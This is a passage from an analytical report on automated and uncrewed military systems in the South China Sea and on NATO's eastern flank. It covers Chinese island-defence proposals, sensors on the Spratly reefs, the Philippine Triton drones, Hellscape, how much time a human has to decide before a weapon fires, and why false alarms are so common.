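Shooting early makes military sense, because a defender who starts far out has more chances to stop a swarm. But the system would use its deadliest weapons at the greatest distance, when it has had the least time to identify the target. Jamming, which usually does no lasting damage, would come afterwards. In peacetime, a more cautious response rule would be to warn and jam an unidentified boat before firing at it.

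Any such rule would also need coordinates, and China has avoided giving them for much of what it claims. Song-Pehamberger and Klein (2026), in *China's maritime hybrid warfare*, note that Beijing has never defined the position of the dashes that mark its claim on maps. It has drawn formal baselines around the Paracels and Scarborough Shoal, but not around its bases in the Spratlys. Programmers would have to choose an exact boundary where diplomats can leave it vague, and foreign crews might not learn where it was until they had crossed it.

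The 2016 tribunal found that Mischief Reef generates no territorial sea, and American warships have sailed close to it to make the same point. If the outer ring treated a close approach as hostile, it would aim at ships that the ruling allows to be there.

### Other Chinese research on automated defence

The island plan resembles an earlier Chinese proposal for a defence of "uncrewed against uncrewed". *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Sun, 2024) proposed that cheap boats and aircraft form several belts around a valuable target. They would confirm a suspicious intruder quickly and strike as soon as they found it. Sun works at the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, which developed the JARI, an armed uncrewed boat, so the institute can build some of the equipment.

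*Constructing naval counter-swarm systems* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy, proposes a way to defend ships against swarms of aerial drones. Such drones are hard to detect, use complicated tactics and cost less than the missiles that ships normally fire at them. Sensors would give early warning over a wide area and track each drone. A network of ships would assess the situation and reorganise itself after losses. Layers of interceptors would then divide up the targets, using cheap weapons as much as possible.

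Shen and colleagues list "pre-emptive interception" as one of the aims. This may only mean shooting down drones well before they reach the fleet. It could also mean attacking the ships or aircraft that carry the drones before they can launch them, which would be much more dangerous in a crisis because crews would be aboard.

The review *Research progress on maritime multi-domain counter-UxS protection system and key technologies* covers close-range defence against small aerial drones, boats, underwater vehicles and divers within sight of a group of ships. Its framework combines reconnaissance, jamming, attack and protection of the ship itself. It also includes checking whether a strike worked, which matters a great deal when dozens of small targets arrive together. The review lists testing of the whole system as future work, which suggests that the individual parts are more developed than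 the combined system.

*Multi-USV Collaborative Search and Response Mechanism for Uncharted Island and Reef Waters* (2026) simulated how eight uncrewed boats might cooperate to find and surround targets in a two-dimensional sea with seven irregular islands. The software divided the water into sub-areas, sent boats to them according to distance and updated the list of sub-areas as the search went on. Once a boat found a target, the software predicted the target's movement, assigned the boats to evenly spaced points on a circle around it and then shrank the circle.

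In a flat simulated sea, the boats covered 93 per cent of the area. After they found a target, their response took 13 seconds on average, and they surrounded it every time without hitting an obstacle. This success is weak evidence of how they would perform among real waves, fishing boats and jamming. The speed still matters because the manoeuvre needs no weapon and a commander might readily allow software to start it. A foreign crew inside a shrinking ring of uncrewed boats could reasonably think that an attack had begun.

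Chinese officers are also interested in linking different services. Nan, Xie and Zhi (2026) write from the air force's perspective in *Joint Air and Missile Defense Operations in the Maritime Domain*. They want warships to support command and control and provide early warning, so that China can intercept aircraft and missiles farther out. Such a system would resemble NATO's data backbone, but under a single national command.

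### Sensors, jammers and guns on the reefs

The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of a Washington think tank, used satellite images to examine recent construction on Fiery Cross, Mischief and Subi reefs, the three largest Chinese bases in the Spratlys. In 2023 and 2024 China built at least six paved areas with fixed antennas on them, all facing the open sea. Vehicles carrying electronic equipment park beside or on top of these arrays, usually in groups of three. AMTI could not identify the exact models, but the groups resemble Chinese jamming units in which each vehicle covers a different band of frequencies.

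Mischief Reef also has a new concrete circle about 50 yards across, with seven smaller platforms inside. AMTI thinks it may be for direction finding (locating the source of a radio signal). China completed two large radomes (domes that protect antennas from the weather) on Subi in early 2025. Fiery Cross and Mischief have had nearly identical pairs since 2017, and an earlier study identified those as surveillance systems with overlapping coverage of the South China Sea.

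These facilities could serve as the "fixed nodes" in the island-defence paper, and the jamming vehicles could serve as its middle ring. Part of the inner ring also exists, since the bases have towers with close-in guns. In 2023 China added nine earth-walled firing positions on Mischief, in groups of three, which could hold artillery, rockets or more close-in guns. Tarpaulins have hidden anything placed there. According to American intelligence reports from 2018, China had also put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three reefs.

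The most suggestive detail is a trench that AMTI saw at Subi during construction of two antenna arrays, connecting them to an older electronic-warfare site and to one of the gun towers. The trench could hold the cable that an automated response system would need between a sensor and a gun, but it could equally hold lines for electricity or ordinary communications. Satellite images can't show what software is running or whether an officer has to approve a shot.

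China's underwater sensors are harder to assess. *China's Intelligentized Maritime Strategy* (Clark, 2025) describes the "Underwater Great Wall", a network of seabed microphones, buoys and underwater drones that a Chinese state shipbuilder presented in 2015. The network is supposed to track submarines and send data to command centres on Hainan and the outposts. But the two working arrays Clark identifies are near Guam and the island of Yap, far outside the South China Sea. Clark also reports that Chinese researchers have had trouble with inconsistent and redundant data, which makes command software less coherent. The same problem would affect the merged threat assessment in the island plan.

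### Chinese uncrewed patrols

China has several uncrewed boats that could patrol these waters. Clark lists the JARI and the L30, a smaller boat that can work in groups to track other vessels or block their way. He concedes that it is hard to judge how reliable they would be in war or how well they work with weapons. There is little public evidence that either boat routinely patrols disputed reefs.

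Some proposed patrols would need little human attention. Zhang, in *Can AI-assisted unmanned vessels be Beijing’s answer to South China Sea patrols?*, reported on an article in a Chinese shipbuilder's magazine that recommended using small wave-powered vessels to patrol around islands, watch for illegal activity and help with rescues. Fins below the hull turn the waves' up-and-down motion into forward thrust, so the vessel can stay out for months without fuel. The American Wave Glider works the same way and can operate for 12 months. The US Navy has used it for surveillance.

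The clearest case of a large Chinese uncrewed system near the Philippines involves a drone mothership. It was one of four Chinese ships that the Philippine Coast Guard accused of illegal marine research in Philippine waters in May 2026. The ship was built to control more than 50 aerial, surface and underwater vehicles at once, according to *Philippines Accuses China of Conducting Illegal Marine Research* (Lopez, 2026). Its stated job is to survey the ocean in three dimensions. Manila objected partly because detailed seabed maps are useful to submarine crews as well as scientists. The coast guard's description of the ship's capacity does not show that the ship launched any drones there.

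China's coast guard already uses drones in its enforcement work, though as tools for its crews. In October 2026 it held a drill near Second Thomas and Sabina shoals, which the Philippines also claims. UA.News' *China holds drone drills near disputed shoals*, relaying Chinese state television, described crews practising surveillance, using water cannon, flying drones and collecting evidence with cameras. In the scenario, people boarded a foreign fishing boat, confiscated the catch and ordered it to leave, so nothing in the reported drill amounted to an automated response.

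Chinese strategists see uncrewed boats as potentially useful to China as well as a threat to islands. Many Chinese and American experts credit the boats with helping Ukraine regain control of the western Black Sea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations*. Chinese naval writers consider uncrewed and deep-sea technology a possible way to dominate important waters against a stronger navy. The outer ring of the island plan, with its fast missile-carrying boats, could support both attack and defence.

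### The Philippines' new sensors

On 22 June 2026 the United States gave the Philippine military four Triton vehicles at Subic Bay, a naval base on the South China Sea coast of Luzon. Marine Technology News' *US Supplies Autonomous Drones to Boost Philippine Maritime Surveillance* put their value at about $13 million. The Triton is a small uncrewed craft that sails on wind and solar power for up to 30 days and collects data above and below the surface. It sends the data through a mesh network, in which vehicles can relay one another's messages. Naval News' *U.S. Transfers Ocean Aero Tritons to Philippine Navy USV Unit* (2026) reported that the Tritons joined a Philippine Navy unit that already operated uncrewed vessels.

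The Triton can switch from sailing to diving without an operator's input, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Gives Four Underwater-Capable Surveillance Drones to the Philippines*. This autonomy in movement involves no decision about force. Majumdar writes in *US transfers Triton unmanned maritime vehicles to Philippines* that the transfer is for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. People ashore decide how to respond to anything the Tritons find.

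A Chinese crew would have trouble confirming that, because the Triton reflects little radar energy and can carry not only cameras but also equipment for hunting mines or submarines. The delivery came just after China had put a floating structure in Scarborough Shoal and imposed sanctions on the Philippine defence secretary, according to Interaksyon's *US gives Philippines solar powered sea drones to boost maritime surveillance* (2026).

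Chinese commentators objected at once. Chen Xiangmiao, of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, told the state-run Global Times that the transfer raised the risk of friction and unintended escalation. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, said without offering evidence that the United States would probably keep remote control of the Tritons and collect their data by satellite. If Chinese commanders believed this, they might treat a Philippine Triton as an American one. China seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines in 2016, so it could realistically interfere with a Triton.

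The Tritons are a small part of a wider effort. In February 2026 Japan gave the Philippine Navy coastal radars worth 600 million yen, its first project for the country under a new military aid scheme, according to the Embassy of Japan in the Philippines' *Ambassador ENDO attends the handover ceremony for coastal radar systems* (2026). August Gaite, a senior Philippine defence official, wants the armed forces to use drones much more widely, but he acknowledged in BusinessWorld's *Manila eyes drones to boost defense amid tensions in South China Sea* (2025) that local engineers still had to move from prototypes to production.

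More sensors will produce more contacts that someone has to identify. In November 2026 the Philippine military monitored 18,241 vessels in and around its waters, and 4,218 of them did not answer a radio challenge, according to SunStar's *66 ships detected in 4 key WPS features in November* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the total, or about 140 a day. The military counted only 66 Chinese navy and coast guard ships at four disputed features that month. A response rule that treated radio silence as hostile would therefore react mostly to vessels other than Chinese navy and coast guard ships.

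### American warships and uncrewed swarms

The most automated American weapons in the region are on crewed ships. US destroyers carry the Aegis combat system, which links radar to missiles. The crew can approve each launch or use a mode called Auto-Special. In this mode, the captain sets criteria in advance, such as a target's speed, height and course, and Aegis fires at anything that meets them unless the crew intervenes. This mode is a response rule with a human on the loop, meant for attacks by fast missiles.

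Chinese destroyers also carry close-in guns that can track targets and fire by themselves, and the two newest Philippine frigates have a Turkish-made gun for the same purpose. Navies do not disclose when they switch these guns to automatic mode, so a rival crew nearby cannot tell whether a person or a program would respond to a sudden movement.

By contrast, many uncrewed American vessels have depended heavily on people. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, described most of the US Navy's uncrewed craft as remotely piloted, with a controller always in the loop. Uncrewed craft are therefore not necessarily autonomous. NMESIS, a missile system with which Philippine troops trained in 2025, carries two anti-ship missiles on a truck without a driver's cab. It also depends on people, since US Marines operate it remotely and decide when to fire.

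Recent exercises point towards greater autonomy. In spring 2026 the US Army demonstrated a swarm of autonomous boats in the Philippines, during an exercise with about 7,000 soldiers from five countries. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army demonstrates autonomous boat swarm in the Philippines*, the boats' task was to protect supplies, which is important in a country of more than 7,600 islands.

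In another American exercise, an autonomous swarm sank the retired frigate USS Simpson, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). AI software also sorted images of ships into more than 20 classes. The test was easier than combat because the frigate could not shoot back, jam radio links or hide among fishing boats. The ships that launched uncrewed systems also had nobody whose main job was to coordinate them, which weakens any promise of human control.

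Some automation saves time without affecting the decision to attack. In March 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps tested software that shared the planned flight paths of rockets so that friendly aircraft could avoid them. The software cut the time this took by up to 80 per cent. The tests took place in South Carolina and Colorado, but the Marines could use the same method on Philippine islands.

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced Drone Dominance, a roughly $1 billion programme to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. These are mainly short-range weapons for ground troops. In the South China Sea, ships or aircraft would first have to carry them close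 to their targets.

### Hellscape and the Taiwan Strait

The best-known American plan for mass uncrewed warfare in Asia is Hellscape, which Admiral Samuel Paparo described in 2024, when he was head of US Indo-Pacific Command. If China sent an invasion fleet towards Taiwan, large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack it in the strait. Paparo wanted them to make the crossing miserable for a month while the rest of the American force got ready.

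Rosenberg, the lead planner of EFDI, told Manea that the two concepts have the same "intellectual DNA". Both try to prevent a fait accompli by an opponent with more forces nearby, and rely on many cheap systems linked by data. In the Taiwan Strait, these systems would operate mostly at sea and in the air, while EFDI concentrates on land. Rosenberg thinks the underlying ideas could be used anywhere.

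Some of Hellscape would carry over to the South China Sea fairly easily. Defenders could use the same uncrewed boats, sensors and data links to watch an approach to a Philippine island, and the islands between Luzon and Taiwan are close enough to the strait to matter in a war there. If China tried to land on a Philippine-held island, defenders would also face a target much like the one Hellscape assumes, with ships full of troops heading for a known shore.

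Hellscape would respond to a fleet so large that its purpose would be hard to mistake, and most civilian ships would probably have left the Taiwan Strait by then. Most confrontations in the South China Sea are far smaller. Around the disputed reefs, Chinese coast guard ships use water cannon, block supply boats and sometimes collide with them. These tactics put pressure on the Philippines without starting a war, and a swarm of attack drones would be far out of proportion to them.

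The Philippines ran the BRP Sierra Madre aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 and still uses the rusting ship as an outpost. In October 2026 Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro said that an attempt to tow it away by force would be an act of war, UA.News reported. Before such an attempt, software trained to recognise landing ships might detect only a tug and some coast guard vessels, as on many other days, so a person would have to judge what the tug was about to do.

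It is also less clear than in the strait who would be attacking and who defending. China already holds the three large Spratly bases, so in a war over them the United States and its allies might be attacking and China defending. The Chinese island-defence paper is closer to Hellscape than anything the Philippines has, in that both would use swarms to hold off a stronger or larger force around an island. Each side could see its own swarm as protection and the other's as preparation for an attack.

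### Status of the systems in both regions

In the table below, "fielded" means armed forces or coast guards have the system, even in small numbers. "Tested" means it has appeared in trials or exercises. "Planned" means an armed force or alliance intends to build it, and "proposed" means it exists only in research papers or recommendations. "None stated" in the last column means no public description of the system specifies who approves its actions.

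| System | Status | Function | Stated human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eastern flank** | | | |
| EFDI uncrewed zone | Planned, with parts tested | Detects, slows and destroys an invading force | A human decides on lethal weapons, according to General Lowin |
| EFDI data backbone | Tested | Passes sensor data and targets between countries | Differs between NATO members |
| Maven Smart System | Fielded | Analyses data for NATO commanders | Commanders decide |
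| MEROPS | Fielded | Destroys drones with small interceptor drones | None stated |
| East Shield and Baltic Defence Line | Partly fielded | Slow an invader with obstacles and watch the border | None stated for the sensors |
| Pantsir (Russia) | Fielded | Shoots down aircraft, missiles and drones | Crew operates it or selects automatic mode |
| V2U (Russia) | Fielded | Finds and attacks targets on the ground | None stated by Russia; autonomous, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
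| **South China Sea and Taiwan Strait** | | | |
| Three-ring island defence (China) | Proposed | Finds, jams and destroys forces approaching an island | None stated |
| Layered ship defence against air swarms (China) | Proposed | Tracks and intercepts groups of aerial drones | None stated |
| Outpost sensors and jamming vehicles (China) | Fielded | Monitor ships, aircraft and signals, and probably jam them | None stated |
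| Wave-powered patrol vessels (China) | Proposed | Watch distant waters for months | None stated |
| Drone mothership (China) | Fielded | Carries more than 50 drones, officially for ocean surveys | None stated |
| Aegis (United States) | Fielded | Defends ships against aircraft and missiles | Crew approves launches or supervises automatic fire |
| NMESIS (United States) | Fielded | Fires anti-ship missiles from an uncrewed truck | Marines operate it remotely and decide to fire |
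| Army boat swarm (United States) | Tested | Protects supplies moving between islands | None stated |
| Triton (Philippines) | Fielded | Collects data above and below the surface | Can dive without operator input; people decide how to respond |
| Hellscape (United States) | Planned for the Taiwan Strait | Delays an invasion fleet with uncrewed swarms | None stated |

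## How automation changes the time left for a human decision

A person can control an automated response system only if an attack leaves enough time to make a decision. An incoming weapon takes a certain time to arrive, and the defenders spend part of it detecting the weapon, passing on data and getting their own weapon to it. Decision time is what remains:

decision time = (distance ÷ speed) − sensing − data transfer − the defending weapon's flight

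The warning time is the incoming weapon's distance from its target when a sensor first detects it, divided by the weapon's speed. If the time left for a human decision comes to zero or less, nobody can approve a shot after detection. The defenders then have to fire automatically, act on an order given in advance, or take the hit.

Automation can give a person more time to decide by speeding up sensing and data transfer, or remove that time by acting without the person's approval.

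### Three attacks with different deadlines

Russia's Geran-2 drone cruises at about 180 kilometres per hour. If radar detects one approaching a town from 15 kilometres away, the defenders have about five minutes of warning.

A ballistic missile is much faster but usually starts farther away. At an average speed of 1.5 kilometres per second, it would cover the roughly 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad to Warsaw in about 200 seconds.

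The Earth's curvature limits the time available to decide how to respond to a sea-skimming missile. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth hides a missile 5 metres above the water until it is quite close. RF Essentials, an engineering website, calculates the range at which the missile appears by adding the radar's distance to the horizon to the missile's. In kilometres, the total is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, increased by a third because the atmosphere normally bends radar beams slightly downwards.

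A radar 20 metres above the water would therefore first detect the missile at about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would arrive 92 seconds later. At 1,000 metres per second, it would take 28 seconds. These figures assume average weather. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* notes that some atmospheric conditions extend a radar's range. Over the sea, they can also create gaps in which the radar misses a missile it would otherwise detect.

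The table subtracts delays from each warning time. The delays are illustrative assumptions, since armed forces keep most of the real figures secret. All times are in seconds.

| Attack | Warning | Sensing and identification | Data transfer | Defending weapon's flight | Decision time at most | Decision time if the weapons meet farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s | 300 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 200 | 110 (4.5 km out) |
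| Ballistic missile at 1.5 km/s | 200 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 20 (60 km out) |
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s | 92 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 68 | 41 (8 km out) |
| Sea-skimming missile at 1,000 m/s | 28 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | None (8 km out) |

The basic formula overestimates the time available for a decision because it assumes the defenders can hit the incoming weapon at the very last moment. The last column corrects this by accounting for the interceptor flying out to meet its target. An interceptor drone that flies for a minute at 75 metres per second meets the attacking drone 4.5 kilometres from the town. The attacker would have needed another 90 seconds to reach the town, so an officer has 110 seconds to decide instead of 200.

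American experience in the Red Sea suggests that such short times are realistic. In early 2024 Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he could see anti-ship ballistic missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement when they were one to two minutes away. He then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's transcript of the programme, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. That is at most a quarter of the time after detection. Four American warships, including the Mason, had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles.

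Trained crews can evidently make good decisions in that time, but the conditions helped them. The Houthis had been attacking ships for months, so a missile rising from Yemen was very likely an attack. Nine seconds is too short to investigate an unclear contact, so a captain can only recognise a situation the crew has rehearsed and choose a response they have prepared.

A ship's captain has no time to decide whether to fire at the fastest sea-skimming missiles. A person still decides, but earlier, when switching on an automatic mode such as Aegis's Auto-Special. The captain may have hours to make that decision, but can't know which object will trigger the system.

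Distances between rival outposts in the South China Sea can be even shorter than in these examples. China's base on Subi Reef is only about 25 kilometres from Thitu, the largest island the Philippines holds in the Spratlys. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cross that gap in a little over 80 seconds, and better radar could not provide more warning than that.

### Speed forced by physics and speed chosen for advantage

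In all three examples, the defenders have to act before the incoming weapon hits the town or the ship. Commanders also want to act quickly when nothing is about to hit them, because speed gives them an advantage. This is usually the case for strikes on missile launchers or troops on the other side of a border. A commander who waits ten minutes may lose an opportunity, but the delay itself doesn't destroy anything.

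Fast strikes on launchers can be very valuable in a war, but in a crisis, the first strike on a launcher across a border could start one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how Iranian crews in that year's war with the United States tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead found them. One military analysis called this cycle a "90-second war" that went on for months. Iran and the United States had already decided to fight, but in a crisis, a 90-second cycle would leave a government almost no time to consider whether it wanted a war.

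The distinction between necessary and chosen speed is less clear when a launcher is about to fire, because destroying it protects people almost as directly as shooting down its missile would. But the defender needs good evidence that a launch is imminent, and a government that wants to strike for other reasons can claim to have that evidence. The rapid attack on Kaliningrad's air defences planned under EFDI is a clearer case of choosing to act quickly, because its main purpose is to let NATO aircraft and reinforcements move.

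Ground forces and boats are slower than missiles, so they give a defender much more time to decide. Armoured vehicles moving at 30 kilometres per hour need half an hour to cover 15 kilometres, and an uncrewed boat moving at 20 metres per second needs more than eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres. In either case an officer could look through a camera, call a neighbouring unit and send a warning. A rule to fire at the first vehicle or boat within seconds would be a choice by the people who wrote it, because the speed of approach does not require it.

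They could have good reasons for that choice. EFDI's planners, for instance, want to stop a fait accompli before the attacker's troops can dig in, but that deadline is hours away. A large attack can also create urgency, since a few operators cannot examine hundreds of vehicles one by one. Neither reason requires a machine to decide on its own that an invasion has begun.

Most of these time calculations do not apply to electronic warfare. A jamming signal travels at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning, and the side that adjusts its frequencies faster gains an immediate advantage. This makes automation hard to avoid, but automated jamming is less dangerous than automatic fire because an operator can usually undo the effects by switching the jammer off.

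### How long governments and allies take

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty lets any member call for consultations when it feels threatened. Russian drones crossed into Poland during the night of 9–10 September 2025, and the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025) counted 19 violations. Poland's military brought down the last drone at 6:45 in the morning, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament about the Article 4 request afterwards. The allies held their talks the same day, helped by a regular meeting already planned, according to the Associated Press' *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025).

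Crewed aircraft can leave more time for a decision. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. An air commander could phone a minister in that time, but 32 governments could not agree on a response. Estonia also requested consultations.

The allies took longer after Russian missiles came down in eastern Poland on 20 November 2026. Poland did not invoke Article 4, and NATO's council scheduled its discussion for 23 November, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO discusses Russia’s violation of Polish airspace*. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reported that on 1 December the alliance was still struggling to decide how to respond.

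NATO's council does not approve individual shots, so the three days do not reduce the 110-second decision time. Secretary General Mark Rutte said that the allied response on 20 November had worked as it should. Governments consult to decide what to do after an incident and to agree on rules for the next one. The shot itself depends mainly on whether the pilot or battery commander already has permission.

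On 17 September 2026, Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast object approaching from Ukraine if it crossed the border, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). The object fell four kilometres short, near Yahodyn. If it was flying at 150 metres per second, it was less than half a minute from Poland. The commander could use the minutes before a possible crossing to decide, and the pilots did not have to ask again. Requiring the object to cross the border first also prevented an unnecessary shot.

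On 20 November, a Swedish Gripen pilot had NATO authorisation to shoot down a suspected cruise missile but held fire because bad weather prevented confirmation of the target by eye or camera, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). A quicker chain of command would have made no difference, though a sensor that could identify the missile through cloud might have. An automated system could have fired on radar data alone, and this time it would have hit the right object. The same rule would be much riskier if a small plane with a broken radio were nearby.

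Even the basic facts took time to establish. On the first day, PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reported two missiles and a suspected drone. Investigators later found that all three objects were Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026).

Ana Birchall, a former Romanian deputy prime minister, thinks NATO should stop trying to establish responsibility before it fires. She argues that pilots may have seconds to judge a threat, while intelligence services may need hours or days to find out who launched it. According to Kurir's *OTKRIVENA VELIKA SLABOST NATO-a!*, a summary of her Newsweek article, she wants commanders to have clear authority in advance, depending on an object's behaviour, its path, its distance from protected sites and the danger to civilians. She does not want them to shoot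 down every unidentified drone automatically.

Lithuania's first interception largely followed this approach. On 15 September 2026 NATO jets destroyed a drone five kilometres from a hydroelectric power plant. The defence minister said afterwards that officials still had to trace its flight path to learn whose it was, according to Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026). Birchall's approach works best against drones, because they have no crew aboard who could be killed by mistake. It works poorly for ships and crewed aircraft, where it matters a great deal who the crew are and what they intend.

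Political caution has often delayed responses more than slow equipment has. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) reported that NATO countries had held fire for years because they feared escalation. After a Russian drone injured two people in the Romanian city of Galați in May 2026, Romania hardened its policy, and one of its F-16s shot down a drone in July. Romania had flown F-16s for years, so the main change was in what its government allowed. According to European Pravda, allies were already seeking in June to give General Grynkewich more freedom to shoot down drones before NATO's July summit.

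Limits on where defenders may fire also shorten the time they have to decide. UA.News noted that in March 2024 a Russian cruise missile flying at nearly 800 kilometres per hour was in Polish airspace for only 39 seconds. Permission to hit such a missile up to 50 kilometres inside Ukraine would add almost four minutes. Poland asked for this permission after the November incident, but Rutte said on 1 December that the allies did not agree, according to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026). Allies who refuse are accepting less time to decide in order to avoid the larger risk of bringing NATO forces closer to taking part in the war.

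### How automation can give people more time

Many writers on military AI assume that automation leaves leaders less time. The AI Frontiers essay makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors and can cut this to less than ten minutes. Under such pressure, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials considered some of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them.

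A defender's software can recover some of the time that a faster missile takes away, so this argument, though good on the attacker's weapons, does not show that automating the defence makes matters worse. Horowitz argues that quicker recognition of a launch "could buy back time" for leaders to consider a response. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People who hear of a threat sooner have a better chance of reasoning deliberately.

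Faster data transfer can greatly increase the time left for a decision. Suppose staff in two countries would take two minutes to pass on the drone's track by phone, while a network such as EFDI's would take 10 seconds. The phone call would use up all 110 seconds in the example above, but the network would leave an officer time to decide.

Better sensor positions can add far more time. By the radar-horizon formula, an aircraft at 9,000 metres could see the missile 5 metres above the sea from about 400 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the warning time would rise from 92 seconds to 22 minutes. This is a geometric limit, and a real radar might not detect so small an object at that distance, but even half the warning time would change what people could do.

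Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said the eastern flank lacks airborne radars able to detect low-flying threats from hundreds of kilometres away, according to Gândul's *NATO ezită să trimită noi sisteme de apărare aeriană în România*. After the November incident, Grynkewich agreed to send one AWACS surveillance aircraft.

Patterns in an opponent's behaviour can also give early warning. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded an American carrier group in the Red Sea, told *60 Minutes* that his crews would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then face a missile attack five or ten minutes later. They worked out that the Houthis were using the drones to improve their aim. Software could look for many such patterns at once, though some of those it found would be coincidences.

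Earlier warnings are usually less certain, because an object 400 kilometres away may turn around, land or crash, as the one near Yahodyn did. More distant sensors also pick up many more harmless objects. If software sends all of them to the same few officers, they may have less time for each object than before, and they will be more tempted to trust the software without checking it (automation bias).

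Machines could also give leaders more time by absorbing the first attack. EFDI's uncrewed zone and Hellscape are both meant to do this. If either plan worked, leaders would have days or weeks to consult allies and decide whether to widen the war. They would also face less public pressure to retaliate immediately if the first losses were drones rather than soldiers.

This seems to be the strongest argument that automation can slow a crisis down, but the machines can absorb the attack only if they are ready to fight before the allies have finished talking. Leaders would gain time for later decisions, such as whether to strike Russian territory, by deciding in advance whether to fight. Because the attacker would be losing soldiers rather than machines, its leaders might feel more pressure to escalate. The delay would last only as long as the supply of drones, which Rosenberg already considers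 too small and too slow to replace.

### When commanders would think and when they would fire sooner

When automation saves time, an officer may use it to fire sooner rather than to think. An officer with 110 spare seconds could check for civilian aircraft, compare data from a second sensor and call a colleague across the border, but the interceptor would then meet the drone 4.5 kilometres from the town, with little chance of a second attempt if it missed. If the officer launched at once, the interceptor would meet the drone 7.8 kilometres out, and a second one launched immediately after a miss would still reach it about 4.7 kilometres out.

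Deliberating before firing makes sense when hitting the wrong target would do great harm and letting a real threat through would not. That is likely in peacetime, when airliners are overhead and a second layer of defence stands behind the first. It is also likely when the object is far from anything valuable, or when a commander can take a reversible step, such as sending a jet to look, while waiting for more information.

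Commanders have stronger reasons to act early when the target may disappear, when they expect to lose their radio links, or when they think the opponent will strike their launchers first. Institutions can also push them to act early. NATO Allied Command Transformation aims to halve the time from information to decision, and an officer who uses the saved minutes to check a doubtful contact will look slow by that measure.

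Horowitz sees the same tension at the nuclear level. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's weapons land, or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch. But leaders generally dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want reliable weapons that they control. He concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. The interceptions over Poland and Lithuania provide some evidence about smaller decisions, but they involved few objects and no open war between the two sides.

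The number of objects could matter most. An officer watching one drone on a quiet night might well spend the full 110 seconds checking what it is. If 40 drones arrived together during a war, the same officer would have less than three seconds for each and would probably let the software launch.

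## How a false or misread alarm could trigger a response

When an officer lets software fire at 40 drones, any mistake the software makes can cause an attack before anyone notices the error. Some alarms are false because nothing hostile is there. People can also misread a correct alarm by mistaking a real, possibly dangerous object for an attack.

### From a bad signal to a launched weapon

Suppose a radar on the Lithuanian border picks up a balloon drifting over from Belarus. In a strong wind it moves about as fast as a small drone, so the radar data fit both. The classification software was trained mostly on recordings of drones and rates "drone" as slightly more likely. The operator's screen shows a drone symbol without any sign of how close the two ratings were. The operator has seen the software identify dozens of objects correctly, and approves the launch of an interceptor.

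In this example, the radar measured correctly, and the software assigned the label that best fitted its training. But each step left out some of the uncertainty, and the operator saw none of it. If the alarm triggered a weapon in a neighbouring country, the officer there would know even less about the original signal.

Jamming can hide an object from radar or fill the screen with noise. It can also cut the link a headquarters would use to send a correction. False signals are harder to notice than jamming because the equipment seems to be working. An opponent can feed a radar fake echoes, or spoof a drone by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals that make it miscalculate its position and fly off course.

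Unfamiliar conditions mostly affect classification. Software trained on examples will usually label a kind of object that was not in its training data, such as a new type of drone, and may give that label a high confidence score. Horowitz raises this problem for nuclear early warning, where developers would have to train software on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Developers have more recordings of drones, but very few of an armoured invasion of a Baltic state.

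### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose it follows 10,000 harmless objects and one hostile one. It detects a hostile object 99 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, this gives 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

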